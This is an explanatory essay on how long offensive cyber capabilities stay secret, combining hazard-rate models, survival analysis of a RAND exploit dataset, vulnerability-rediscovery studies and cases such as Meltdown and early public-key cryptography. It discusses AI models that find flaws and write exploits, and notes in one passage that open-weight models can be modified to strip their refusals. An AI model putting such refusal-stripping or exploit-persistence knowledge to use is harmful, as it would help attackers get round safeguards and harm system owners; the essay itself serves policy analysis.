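# How long offensive cyber capabilities stay private

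## What a private offensive capability is and how it stops being private

An offensive cyber capability is a means of breaking into or disrupting a computer system without its owner's permission. It may be knowledge of a single programming mistake, a piece of attack code, a technique for finding such mistakes or, more recently, an AI model that can find them and write the attack code. Intelligence agencies, the contractors who sell to them, criminals and security firms all keep such capabilities secret. They are valuable partly because they are secret, since defenders cannot fix a mistake they don't know about. They lose value when somebody else finds the same mistake, the software's maker fixes it, or the attack code gets out.

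The speed of that decay bears on an old policy dispute over whether a government that finds a flaw should keep it secret or tell the maker. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study of 207 exploits from one private research group, framed the dispute in terms of how many of the same flaws rival states hold. If the overlap is large, a government that stays silent leaves its own citizens exposed and gains little, but if it is small, disclosure gives up the government's own tools and takes almost none away from its rivals. AI developers now face a similar choice when they decide who may use a model that is good at hacking.

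### The life of one flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Official definitions are broader. One quoted by CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, also covers weaknesses in an organisation's security procedures and internal controls. A glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, uses the phrase "known weakness" without specifying who has to know about it. Most of what follows depends on who knows about a flaw, and an invented example helps show why.

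Suppose a company sells a file-transfer server called Ferry, which thousands of firms use to exchange documents. In January 2015 it releases a version in which a programmer has forgotten to check the length of a file name. Nobody notices until March 2018, when an analyst at Alder, a government contractor, finds the mistake. Finding it doesn't mean Alder can use it, because many flaws can't be exploited. By April the analyst has written an exploit, which is code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. The median time to develop an exploit in Ablon and Bogart's data was 22 days.

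In June 2020 a second group, Birch, which works for another state, finds the same mistake and also keeps quiet. Specialists call this rediscovery, or a bug collision. In February 2024 a university researcher finds the mistake too and reports it to Ferry's maker. In May 2024 the maker releases a patch, a change to the software that removes the mistake, together with a public notice. Within weeks criminals who had never heard of the mistake have their own exploits and are attacking every unpatched Ferry server they can reach. Some firms install the patch promptly and others slowly, and it takes a year to reach nine in ten servers.

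Until May 2024 the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix has been released. It then became an n-day, a vulnerability with a published fix that many machines have not installed. NIST's *zero day attack* entry requires a "previously unknown" flaw, while Ablon and Bogart require only that the public has no fix. Only the second definition covers the flaw between February and May 2024, when Ferry's maker knew of the mistake but its customers had no protection. That definition is also easier to apply, because a patch has a release date and there is no comparable date for when a flaw became known.

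Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, divided the life of a vulnerability into six events: introduction, discovery, private exploitation, disclosure, public exploitation and the release of a fix. He warned that they need not come in that order. In *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), for example, the vendor's fix preceded public disclosure in about 78% of the cases. When the vendor announced the flaw before fixing it, customers waited 40 days on average for the fix, though that average rests on only seven cases.

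### Private lifetime, exclusive period and working life

People who ask how long Alder's capability lasted may mean any of three durations. The private lifetime runs from the first private discovery until the public knows, which for Alder was March 2018 to May 2024, a little over six years. The exclusive period runs from the same discovery until a second party has the capability, whether or not that party tells anyone. Alder's ended in June 2020, after two years and three months, and Alder had no way of noticing. For almost four more years, its managers could have kept believing that only they could break into Ferry servers, while Birch was breaking into them too, perhaps even in Alder's own country.

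The third duration is how long the exploit works on real targets. It began in April 2018 and had not ended in May 2025, when a tenth of the servers still lacked the patch. If an attacker wants to break into one particular hospital that never updates its software, publication changes little. Organisations that do update can be slow. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that search for flaws, cites a finding that a patch for client software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

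An exploit can also stop working before the flaw it uses becomes public. Of Ablon and Bogart's 207 exploits, 21 relied on mistakes that programmers had removed while rewriting the code for other reasons, apparently without recognising them as security flaws. Those exploits failed against the current version of the product but still worked against older ones. Another 13 relied on flaws in products whose makers had stopped issuing updates, so those flaws will never be patched. Microsoft patched one flaw in its own product, but the same flaw remained unnoticed in another company's product that had reused the code.

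Outsiders can measure working life best of the three, since they can scan for unpatched machines. They can seldom reconstruct private lifetime or the exclusive period. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected every dated record they could find for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks. They had a disclosure date for 98% of them and a discovery date for fewer than one in ten. Nearly all of those discovery dates came from Red Hat, a Linux distributor, and marked the day Red Hat learned of the flaw. None of the 3,758 had a public record of the day somebody told the maker. Estimates of private lifetime therefore depend on the rare cases in which a holder opens its own files. The exclusive period is even harder to estimate, because that would take the files of two holders who are hiding from each other.

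### A flaw, a method and a model

Alder's secret was a single mistake in a single product, and one patch ended it. A method is a way of looking for flaws or attacking them that yields many exploits, such as the insight that programs of a certain sort tend to mishandle a certain kind of file. It survives the loss of any one flaw, until a lost flaw reveals the method. Ablon and Bogart describe a well-known computer worm that turned out to have used flaws in the way software handles fonts. Once researchers learned this, they looked for more font flaws and, according to the report, nearly eliminated the class. Anyone who held an unrelated font exploit at the time lost it through no fault of their own. But an exploit can survive when others find and publish a flaw close to its own in the code. Of 24 such exploits in the same data, nine were still alive when the study closed.

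An AI model can go further and supply both flaws and exploits on request. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and thousands of serious flaws elsewhere. In tests on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, while an earlier Anthropic model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of exploits and to join those into complete attacks.

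Patching flaws, however many, does not take such a model away from its holder. Anthropic announced Mythos publicly but withheld access to it, whereas Alder's exploit was itself secret. The model's exclusive period ends when someone else has an equally good model. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that OpenAI was finishing something similar for a small set of companies. If the source was right, Anthropic was about to lose its exclusive position, but the public was no closer to having the capability.

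How far the public is from having a private capability depends on how the developer offers the model. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through its own service, where it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them, for instance to remove the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Lbath and colleagues use four levels of access: systems that only the developing organisation can use, systems for selected partners, systems that anyone can sign up for, and open weights. They rate a system by its least available part, so a public model with a secret harness still counts as a private capability. The harness is the software around a model that gives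 it tools, splits up the work and checks results, and much of the skill may lie there. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it, which Lbath and colleagues put at about eight months on security benchmarks.

### The hazard rate

Leaks, rediscovery and disclosure can all be described by a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a capability still private stops being private. If a large stock of secrets all face the same constant rate *h*, the holder loses the same fraction of the remaining secrets in each period, so the stock shrinks exponentially. The share still private after time *t* is e^(−*h* × *t*), and the mean life is 1 ÷ *h*. Rescorla used the same curve for rediscovery and pointed out the odd consequence that a flaw kept secret for ten years is exactly as likely to come out next year as one found yesterday.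 Ablon and Bogart also fitted the curve to their exploits, with a rate of 0.145 a year.

Now let there be several routes out of secrecy, each with a constant rate and each independent of the others. A secret survives only if it survives every route, so the survival shares multiply, and multiplying exponentials means adding their rates:

share still private after *t* years = e^(−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + …) × *t*)

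mean life in years = 1 ÷ (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + …)

In an example with invented rates, outsiders find and publish flaws like Ferry's at 0.06 a year, and exploits leak from groups like Alder at 0.09 a year. The combined rate is 0.15 a year, so an exploit stays private for 6.7 years on average. About 86% of exploits are still private after one year and 47% after five. If Alder could stop leaks entirely, the average would rise to 16.7 years, so tighter security would be worth a good deal of money.

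Then a new search tool raises the rate of outside discovery from 0.06 to 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of outside discovery within a year. The total rate is now 1.09 a year, and the mean life falls to about 11 months. Stopping every leak would now gain Alder only one month, because slowing the less likely routes adds little time when one route accounts for most of the total rate.

The exclusive period is shorter on average than the private lifetime, because secret rediscovery ends exclusivity without making the capability public. If groups like Birch silently find the same flaws at a rate of 0.10 a year, that adds to the 0.15 a year at which capabilities stop being private. Exclusivity then ends at a rate of 0.25 a year, so the mean exclusive period is four years, compared with a mean private lifetime of 6.7 years.

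These estimates rest on the two assumptions, and both are doubtful. Routes can depend on one another. If a target catches Alder's exploit in use and its security staff publish the flaw, a tally of past losses might count that event as both a leak and a discovery. If 0.03 of each invented rate consists of such shared events, the true total is 0.12 and the mean life is 8.3 years, so simply adding the rates made the mean life look too short. The dependence can also work against the holder. Rescorla thought that the public was more likely to learn of an attacker's flaw because the attacker used it on an alert victim than through independent discovery. If he was right, Birch's arrival in 2020 made Alder's secret less safe as well as less exclusive. None of the exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that a customer's use had ever exposed their flaws, and most blamed routine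 changes to the code. But they could not see what their customers did with the exploits, which weakens their testimony.

The lifetimes of flaws can also be linked because searchers use similar tools. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven AI models searched for flaws in the core of Windows and produced 110 findings, covering 70 distinct defects. For 77 of the 110 findings, at least one other model had examined the same function by the same point in its own run. A holder whose flaws all came from one model should therefore expect to lose many of them at around the same time once others get a comparable model. The average survival rate might still be right for such a stock, but the share left after five years could be nearly everything or nearly nothing, rather than the expected 47%.

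Rates also change. If the invented total stays at 0.15 a year for three years after discovery and then jumps to 1.09, the mean private lifetime is about three years, less than half of what the early record would have suggested. Something like that jump may be under way. Among flaws whose age they could establish, Lbath and colleagues found that severe ones at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often in 2026 as in 2025. Nobody knows how many of these were in private stocks before they were reported, but such stocks do contain old flaws in widely used code, so it would be surprising if their holders had lost none.

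The average rate at which outsiders find private flaws can fall over time even if no single flaw becomes harder to find. Suppose half the flaws are easy, with a discovery rate of 1 a year, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.05 a year. The hazard rate for the whole group starts at about 0.53 a year and falls to about 0.10 after three years, because outsiders have found most of the easy flaws and those left are mostly hard. Someone who looked only at the survivors would wrongly conclude that flaws become harder to find as they age.

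## How long undisclosed flaws have survived

Ablon and Bogart's 2017 study used a vulnerability research group's own records of its secret flaws. They knew of no earlier public research based on such records. They call the group BUSBY to hide its identity. Some of BUSBY's staff had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart treated its collection as a rough stand-in for a national arsenal.

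The 207 exploits in the collection date from 2002 to 2016 and attack the products of 64 vendors, most often Microsoft (55 exploits), Linux (39) and Apple (14). BUSBY withheld another 20 to 30, mostly recent ones, because they related to current operations.

### Deciding whether a flaw is still secret

Three analysts spent a week going through BUSBY's code and documentation to date each exploit. They counted an exploit's life from the day a researcher found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting, a date they usually took from the code repository's log and in a few cases from a developer's memory. They also noted when the exploit first worked reliably, and the 22-day median for development time comes from the 159 cases where they had both dates. Nearly a third took a week or less. One in ten took more than 90 days and the slowest took 955, though a long gap could mean that the developer had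 shelved the flaw until a customer wanted it. Exploits that took longer to develop did not live longer.

The analysts counted an exploit as dead once an outsider had mentioned its flaw in public, even if that person had taken it for an ordinary bug. To check, they spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, searching the web, vulnerability databases and mailing lists for function names and other details peculiar to it. BUSBY let them run the exploit against the latest version of the product, the obvious test, in only a few cases. A short search can miss an obscure post, which would make some lifetimes look too long, while counting every casual mention as a death makes others look too short. The searches also could not detect a rival who had found a flaw and kept quiet.

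By March 2016, outsiders had made 75 of the 207 flaws public, 69 of them with a patch or advisory. Another 66 were still secret in products that their makers supported. The analysts couldn't determine the status of 24. Among the remaining 42, code rewrites had disabled 21 exploits, another 13 exploits were for abandoned products, and BUSBY had published eight flaws itself.

### Estimating lifetimes before they end

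Ablon and Bogart based their estimates on 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and were either still secret or had been made public by outsiders. Of these, 63 had become public and 64 were still secret. The 63 public exploits had stayed secret for about 2.3 years on average, calculated from the study's life table with each disclosure placed in the middle of its year. That figure is far too short as an estimate for the whole group because it leaves out the exploits that were still secret when the study closed. An exploit built in 2013, for example, could be included in the average only if it became public within three years.

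Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients outlive a trial, can also handle exploits that are still alive when a study ends. It counts each one as having lasted at least as long as it was observed. The calculation goes year by year. Of the 127 exploits, 26 died in their first year, and five more reached the end of the study before they were a year old. If those five count as present for half the year, 26 out of 124.5 died, or 21%, so 79% survived. Of the 96 exploits that entered their second year, about 11% died. Multiplying the two years' survival rates gives 71% surviving two years, and the later years are calculated the same way.

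Calculating a mean lifetime requires the whole survival curve down to zero, but this curve stops at about 20% because some of the oldest exploits were still secret. Ablon and Bogart filled in the rest by assuming a constant hazard rate, which is best estimated by dividing the number of deaths by the total time under observation. With 63 deaths in about 434 exploit-years, the rate is 0.145 a year. The mean life is the reciprocal, 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years.

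The assumption can be checked against the observed part of the curve. If exploits die at a constant rate, a share *q* of them will have died after −ln(1 − *q*) × 6.9 years.

| | Observed in BUSBY's exploits | Constant rate of 0.145 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lost within the first year | 21% | 13.5% |
| A quarter lost by | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |
| Half lost by | 5.1 years | 4.8 years |
| Three-quarters lost by | 9.5 years | 9.6 years |

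A constant rate fits the middle of the age range well but underestimates losses in the first year. It predicts that 13.5% of exploits become public in that year, below the 95% interval of 15% to 29%. Estimating the rate separately by age gives about 0.23 a year in the first year and 0.115 afterwards. Ablon and Bogart considered the rate roughly constant because the uncertainty at any single age is wide, but they also noted that the exploits that became public often did so within a year. A mixture of flaws that are easy and hard to find would produce this pattern. A new exploit has about a one in five chance of becoming public within a year, while one that survives its first year might last almost nine more.

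The near-perfect match at 9.5 years is much weaker evidence than it looks, because only three exploits remained under observation at the age of nine, and 9.53 years is the age at which one of them died. The interval for the share surviving ten years runs from 4% to 44%. The claim that a quarter of exploits last beyond nine and a half years therefore rests on one death, compared with about thirty for the claim that a quarter are gone within a year and a half.

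The study found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted how long it would stay secret. Exploits for open-source software lasted 6.5 years on average, and those for closed software lasted 6.9. Exploits that work over a network lasted 5.1 years, compared with 7.6 for those that need existing access to the machine, and Linux exploits outlasted Windows ones by about two years. The confidence intervals overlap in every case, but with 63 deaths divided among so many categories, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

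Customers expect exploits to last much less than 6.9 years. One exploit team told Ablon and Bogart that buyers were happy with 12 months. The team preferred that code changes break its exploits after 18 months so that it could sell new ones.

### Why the same exploits give 5.7% a year

The study's other headline figure is that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. If that were the yearly chance of losing any one live exploit, exploits would last about 17 years on average. The study calculated its two headline figures in different ways.

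To get the 5.7%, Ablon and Bogart went through the history of 192 exploits in one-year windows, as if BUSBY had thrown out its dead exploits at the end of each year. They calculated the share of the stock that died in each window and took the median, 5.76%. In a typical year, about 29% of the stock consisted of exploits that code rewrites had disabled or whose status was uncertain, and by definition none of these could count as dead. Counting only the exploits that were living or had just died raises the figure to about 8%. New exploits also joined the stock during each window, so some had been exposed for only weeks when it closed.

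The median lowers the figure further because it is unaffected by how bad the worst years were. The yearly shares had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, more than the median itself. With 30-day windows, the same analysis gives a median of zero, because no exploit died in most months, even though about 40% of the exploits died over the 14 years. Ablon and Bogart warned that their data give an overlap anywhere from under 1% to 40%, depending on the window. People who argue over the overlap seldom state the window.

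A rate of 5.7% is reasonable for planning how many exploits to replace in a normal year, but someone deciding whether to keep a particular flaw secret should use 13.5%, or about 21% if the flaw is new. The choice matters because Ablon and Bogart cite the low overlap as a possible argument for stockpiling, and that argument is weaker if the overlap is one in five. All of these rates count only discoveries that became public. Ablon and Bogart had wanted to compare BUSBY's stock with a rival's but couldn't get one, so they used public discoveries as a substitute, which they called a weak assumption.

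### Exploits that end without a discovery

The lifetime estimate leaves out the 21 exploits that code rewrites disabled, because nobody had discovered their flaws. A holder who wants to attack current versions of the software would still have lost them. If they lasted about 3.4 years, the average observation time in the study, including them would lower the mean lifetime from 6.9 years to about 6.

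In BUSBY's record, outsiders made 75 flaws public and rewrites removed 21. Discovery would still be more common even if all 24 unsettled cases were rewrites. Most of the developers in the study nevertheless blamed code changes for their lost exploits. They may have been right about their own stocks, or they may have noticed only that an exploit had failed, without finding out why.

The estimate also omits the eight flaws that BUSBY published, some of them because it expected others to find them soon. Leaving these out probably makes private lifetimes look a little longer than they were. Omitting the 20 to 30 exploits that BUSBY withheld has the opposite effect, since most were presumably still private and working.

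New defences can disable an exploit while its flaw stays secret and unfixed. Before 2007, most exploits that corrupted a program's memory did so in the stack, the simpler of two regions where programs keep data. Security vendors then added protections for the stack, and exploit developers moved to the other region, the heap, until it was protected as well. Code changes can also make a flaw exploitable. BUSBY held one that it couldn't exploit in the 32-bit version of a system. The flaw became exploitable when the 64-bit version came out, and it lasted more than five years before a patch. An exploit that chains several flaws together is counted here as dead as soon as one of them becomes public, but its developer may be able to get it working again by substituting another flaw.

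### What use does to a lifetime

BUSBY's files record when its researchers found a flaw, but not what customers did with the exploit. One research team told Ablon and Bogart that 99% of its exploits went to customers, and another said about half did. So some of BUSBY's exploits were probably used heavily and others never, and the 6.9-year mean includes both.

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied only flaws that attackers had used, with data from 11 million Windows computers whose owners had agreed to share it with the antivirus company Symantec. They began with publicly known flaws, looked up which malicious programs exploited them, and collected the digital fingerprints of those programs' files. Then they searched an archive of downloads going back to February 2008 for the earliest copy of each file. If a copy predated the flaw's disclosure, they had found a zero-day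 attack.

They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of eight months and a mean of 312 days, though the dates they list for the 18 flaws average nearer to 360 days. The mean is best compared with the 2.3-year average for the BUSBY flaws that had become public. Comparing it with 6.9 years would overstate how much use shortens a flaw's life, because all 18 flaws had become public by the time of the study, whereas half of BUSBY's 127 had not.

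Some of that smaller gap is also an artefact. Bilge and Dumitras started the clock at the first attack they could see, and the attacker may have held the flaw for months or years before that. Their data began in February 2008, so a flaw disclosed that December could show at most ten months of attacks. By their listed dates, the ten flaws disclosed in 2008 and 2009 had been under attack for seven months on average, and the eight disclosed in 2010 and 2011 for about 18. The simpler explanation for this increase is that the data covered more time before the later disclosures, though attackers may have become stealthier. Bilge and Dumitras told readers to treat their durations as lower bounds.

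Their method also missed many attacks. A later summary, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), reports that Symantec's analysts had counted 43 zero-days over the same four years. The search could not detect attacks on websites, malware whose files differed from victim to victim, or attacks so narrowly targeted that few of the 11 million machines would encounter them. An attacker who hits a handful of chosen targets probably keeps a flaw secret longer than one who attacks widely, so the missing cases may well include some of the longest-lived flaws.

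Even so, the 18 flaws are good evidence that an exploit can keep working after it is first used. Most were used against fewer than 1,000 machines. The flaw with the most victims, one of four that the Stuxnet worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, was exploited on 1.5 million machines and also survived the longest. This shows that defenders can overlook a very large attack, though not that wide use is safe, because a longer-lived attack has more time to collect victims. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* explains that the attacker can strike again until the target has noticed the attack, worked out which flaw it used, analysed the code, and written and installed a patch. Making the code harder to detect or remove gives the attacker more time.

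How much use shortens an exploit's life depends on how often the holder attacks and how likely each attack is to expose the flaw. Suppose an unused exploit faces BUSBY's rate of 0.145 a year, and assume for illustration that each operation has a 2% chance of exposing the flaw. One operation a year lowers the mean life from 6.9 years to 6.1. Ten a year lower it to 2.9 years, and fifty to about ten months. The same exploit could therefore last years with an intelligence agency that uses it sparingly and less than a year with a criminal gang that uses it often.

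Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons, unlike other weapons, can cause harm only for a limited time. That time depends on the flaw, the means of access, the payload (the part that does the damage), the attacker and the defender. BUSBY's long lifetimes don't refute this, because many of those exploits may have gone unused. A payload that wipes a company's disks is also noticed at once and prompts an investigation, while a spying tool is designed to go unnoticed. Smeets suggests that this short life may explain why states have deployed cyberweapons less than espionage tools. The Symantec data can't test that, since they don't separate sabotage from spying.

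Smeets also concludes that short-lived weapons favour great powers and need a different kind of funding from conventional arms. The exploit itself seems to be relatively cheap. Ablon and Bogart estimated its labour cost at about $30,000, though that excludes test equipment and searches that find nothing. They also report one estimate of $1 million for an implant, the software that keeps an attacker inside a system after the exploit has let them in. If those figures are roughly right, a small state could afford to replace a lost flaw, and a great power's advantage lies in everything that has to be built around it.

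### The age of the evidence

BUSBY's data end in March 2016 and Symantec's in 2012, so both predate the large-scale use of AI to find bugs. Public records rarely include the date a flaw was discovered, so a successor to the 2017 study would need another holder of undisclosed flaws to share its records.

It isn't clear whether lifetimes were getting longer or shorter even before AI. Ablon and Bogart say in their summary that outsiders found flaws from after 2008 faster than earlier ones, but in their analysis chapter they say that a number of exploits from 2008 onwards lasted longer. They warn that the pattern may be an accident of when the study ended.

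Lbath and colleagues counted a 6- to 11-fold rise in reports of old, severe flaws. If AI made outsiders discover private flaws at six times BUSBY's rate, the mean life would fall from 6.9 years to about 14 months, and a holder would lose 58% of a stock in a year. At eleven times the rate, the mean life would be under eight months. The true multiple for private stocks could be smaller if AI mostly finds flaws that professionals had passed over as useless.

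Ablon and Bogart gave differences in technique as one reason for the small overlap between private and public finds. Fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input until it crashes, often finds different flaws than reading the code by hand, and some exploit teams prided themselves on never using automated tools. AI models may increase the overlap because they can read code too, so anyone with access to a good one can now search where only a few specialists used to look.

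## How soon someone else finds the same thing

Ablon and Bogart could see when the public found flaws that one holder had kept secret. To estimate how often any two searchers find the same flaw, other researchers have used software makers' records. After someone reports a flaw, the maker usually needs weeks or months to release a patch, and another person may report the same flaw in the meantime. The share of flaws that receive such a duplicate report serves as a rediscovery rate.

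### Counting duplicate reports

Ozment's 2005 paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, is an early count of flaws that more than one party found independently. Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 covered 288 flaws and credited a reporter for 182 of them. Ozment picked out the bulletins that thanked more than one party, then read the reporters' announcements or wrote to them to make sure they hadn't worked together. That left 14 flaws, or 7.7% of the 182, two of which had three independent finders. Rescorla had argued that rediscovery was rare enough to ignore when deciding whether outsiders should hunt for flaws, and Ozment concluded that the 14 flaws disproved this.

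Ozment also thought that 7.7% was probably too low, because the count stops when the patch comes out and people have little reason to report a flaw after that. He estimated that Microsoft usually needed less than three months to release a patch, but half of his 14 flaws had waited more than four months. A slow patch gives someone else more time to find the same flaw. In one case the second report arrived about two years after the first.

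*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) applied the same idea to a much larger set of records. It covered flaws that the software's makers had rated high or critical (and, for OpenSSL, medium). It counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it, and counted it only once however many duplicates it had. In a typical case, Google's own staff found a Chrome flaw on 17 January 2015, and an outside programme that buys flaws reported it on 5 February.

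| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a duplicate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is the least reliable. In 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw that had gone unnoticed for about three years, within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so this well-known rediscovery isn't one of the two duplicates. Someone close to the project also told the study's researchers that it might patch a flaw within seven days, which leaves a second finder very little time.

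### Why the first figure was too high

An earlier version of the study, published in July 2017, had larger numbers. According to the summary in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017), independent parties had found 15 to 20% of more than 4,300 flaws at least twice within a year. For Chrome, the researchers had relied on the label "duplicate" in the project's public bug tracker. After critics pointed out problems, the researchers found that many of these duplicates came from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system, which files its own reports and had sometimes filed the same flaw twice. Others came from one person reporting a flaw more than once.

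For the October revision, they checked the Chrome duplicates by hand, keeping only those that two different parties had found and dropping flaws that had never reached the stable version. They applied the same rule to Firefox, whose rediscovery rate fell from 17.1% to 14.0%. They still counted flaws that both ClusterFuzz and an outsider had found as duplicates, which seems right if the concern is attackers, since they can run fuzzers too.

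The team also removed a more dramatic claim, that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for as many as a third of the zero-days seen in attacks each year. Herr and Schneier had reached that figure by applying the July rates to someone else's guess at the size of the government's stock. In October Herr and colleagues wrote that no public research had established how government-held flaws differ from others, and they made no claim about any agency's stock.

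### Whether these are yearly rates

Herr and colleagues say that 10.8% to 21.9% of flaws are found again within a year. But they could only observe rediscovery until the patch came out, and most flaws were patched in much less than a year. For Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a duplicate within a month of the first report, 9.5% within three months and 10.2% within a year. In both Chrome and Android, over 60% of rediscoveries came in the first month.

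The Android part of that claim is less precise than it sounds, because Google supplied the dates by month. Only 20 of the 77 duplicates fell in the same month as the original report, and the share passes 60% only with duplicates from the following month included.

The curve may flatten because people find the easy flaws quickly and the others hardly ever. It may also flatten because patches come out and people stop reporting. Herr and colleagues left the effect of the patch window to later work. If Chrome's first-month rate had continued and nobody had patched anything, someone else would have found 58% of the flaws within a year. The true yearly rate for unpatched Chrome flaws was therefore between about 11% and 58%, probably nearer the bottom, since people do find the easy flaws first. The 10.8% that some policy papers quote as a chance per year is a minimum.

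### Why the rates exceed BUSBY's

The revised rates for Chrome and Android are still about two to four times the 5.7% a year that Ablon and Bogart calculated for BUSBY's stock. Part of the gap comes from which flaws were counted. BUSBY kept those its researchers thought worth exploiting, whereas Herr and colleagues took whatever the makers had rated as severe, some of which may be useless to an attacker. Their data also included only flaws that someone had reported to the maker, which are by definition the kind that reporting researchers find. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), gave them figures suggesting that more serious flaws collide less often, with a collision rate of 16.9% in the most severe class and 28.1% in the next.

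Far more people also study Chrome and Android than some of the products that BUSBY's exploits attacked. Google pays bounties on both, runs fuzzers against its own code and employs people to break it, and any two of these efforts could find the same bug. Ablon and Bogart counted only finds that became public, and the stock they studied included exploits that had already stopped working for other reasons.

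The gap would be wider if the studies had used equal counting windows, because Ablon and Bogart watched for a full year at a time, while Herr and colleagues mostly watched for weeks. It narrows a good deal if one looks only at BUSBY's new exploits, about 21% of which became public in their first year, close to the Android figure.

Like Ablon and Bogart, Herr and colleagues had no rival service's stock to compare. They mention one small sample from a real arsenal, the US National Security Agency (NSA) tools published by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. Attackers had already discovered one of the five serious flaws in that collection. That is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 72%. Herr and colleagues also advised scepticism, because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock had leaked.

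### Why finds cluster

Searchers evidently concentrate on some flaws and neglect others. If they searched at random, an average of 0.114 extra finders per flaw would produce Chrome's 10.8% rediscovery rate, and only about 6% of the rediscovered flaws would have more than one extra finder. Herr and colleagues found that about 20% did. For Firefox and Android, the expected shares are 7% and 12%, but the observed share was around 30% for both. One flaw in their data had 11 duplicates.

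Ozment listed several reasons to expect different people to find the same flaw. People use the same tools, and a fuzzer that crashes a program for one user will often crash it the same way for another. A product's security may depend on a small part of its code, so everyone reads the same few files. When somebody describes a new kind of mistake, others look for more of them, as they did with font flaws. Researchers also follow fashions in what they target. Between August and October 2004, they published 22 flaws in the libraries that open image files, which few people had previously thought of as a way to break into a computer.

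Herr and colleagues add that people who look for flaws watch one another's work. In 2017 two well-known Google researchers published a series of flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner, and anyone following them could work out that there were more to find. Someone who then searches the scanner may find a flaw that another person has already reported. Even if they didn't know about that report, the overlap is hardly a coincidence.

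Several groups separately found Meltdown and Spectre, a pair of processor flaws. To save time, modern processors run instructions before checking whether the program may see the result, and discard the result if it may not. The discarded work leaves traces in the processor's cache, a small fast memory, and a hostile program can read secrets from them. Some affected designs dated from the mid-1990s. Jann Horn of Google reported both flaws to the chip makers in June 2017. By the time the flaws became public in January 2018, teams at the German firm Cyberus Technology and at Graz University of Technology had each found Meltdown too, and a group that included the cryptographer Paul Kocher had found Spectre.

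Meltdown went undiscovered for twenty years and was then found several times within months. That would be strange if the chance of discovery were equally small every year, but it is much less strange given what researchers were reading. Specialists had spent the previous few years studying what information caches leak, and in July 2017 one of them, Anders Fogh, published an account of his failed attempt at something close to Meltdown. A spy agency that had found the flaw in 2010 could not have inferred from seven years without a rediscovery that the secret would last an eighth.

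Clustering can also produce a high duplicate rate even when the yearly rate is low. Suppose that in only one year out of ten, a fashion leads three teams to search a given piece of code, and each has a 50% chance of finding the flaw there. In an average year, the chance that any of them finds it is about 9%. But once one team has found it, the chance that at least one of the others finds it in the same year is 75%. So a holder can reasonably expect to keep a flaw for some time if they found it with a technique nobody else uses, but not if they found it by following the latest conference talk.

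### Methods last longer

At least in cryptography, the time between a secret discovery and its public rediscovery is easier to establish for methods than for flaws, because governments and companies have sometimes released their old papers. The best-known case is public-key encryption, which lets a sender encrypt a message with a key that the receiver has published, so the two need not share a secret beforehand. It protects messages rather than attacking them, but it shows how long a new idea can stay inside one organisation.

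James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had the idea of public-key cryptography in 1969 but no practical way to carry it out. According to the Cambridge textbook chapter *Non-secret encryption*, his colleague Clifford Cocks found a simple one in November 1973. It was essentially RSA, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman announced four years later, as The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* recounts. In 1974 a third GCHQ employee, Malcolm Williamson, devised a scheme very similar to the one Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. Diffie and Hellman had also started with the same general idea and no workable version of it, so the public researchers repeated GCHQ's steps in much the same order.

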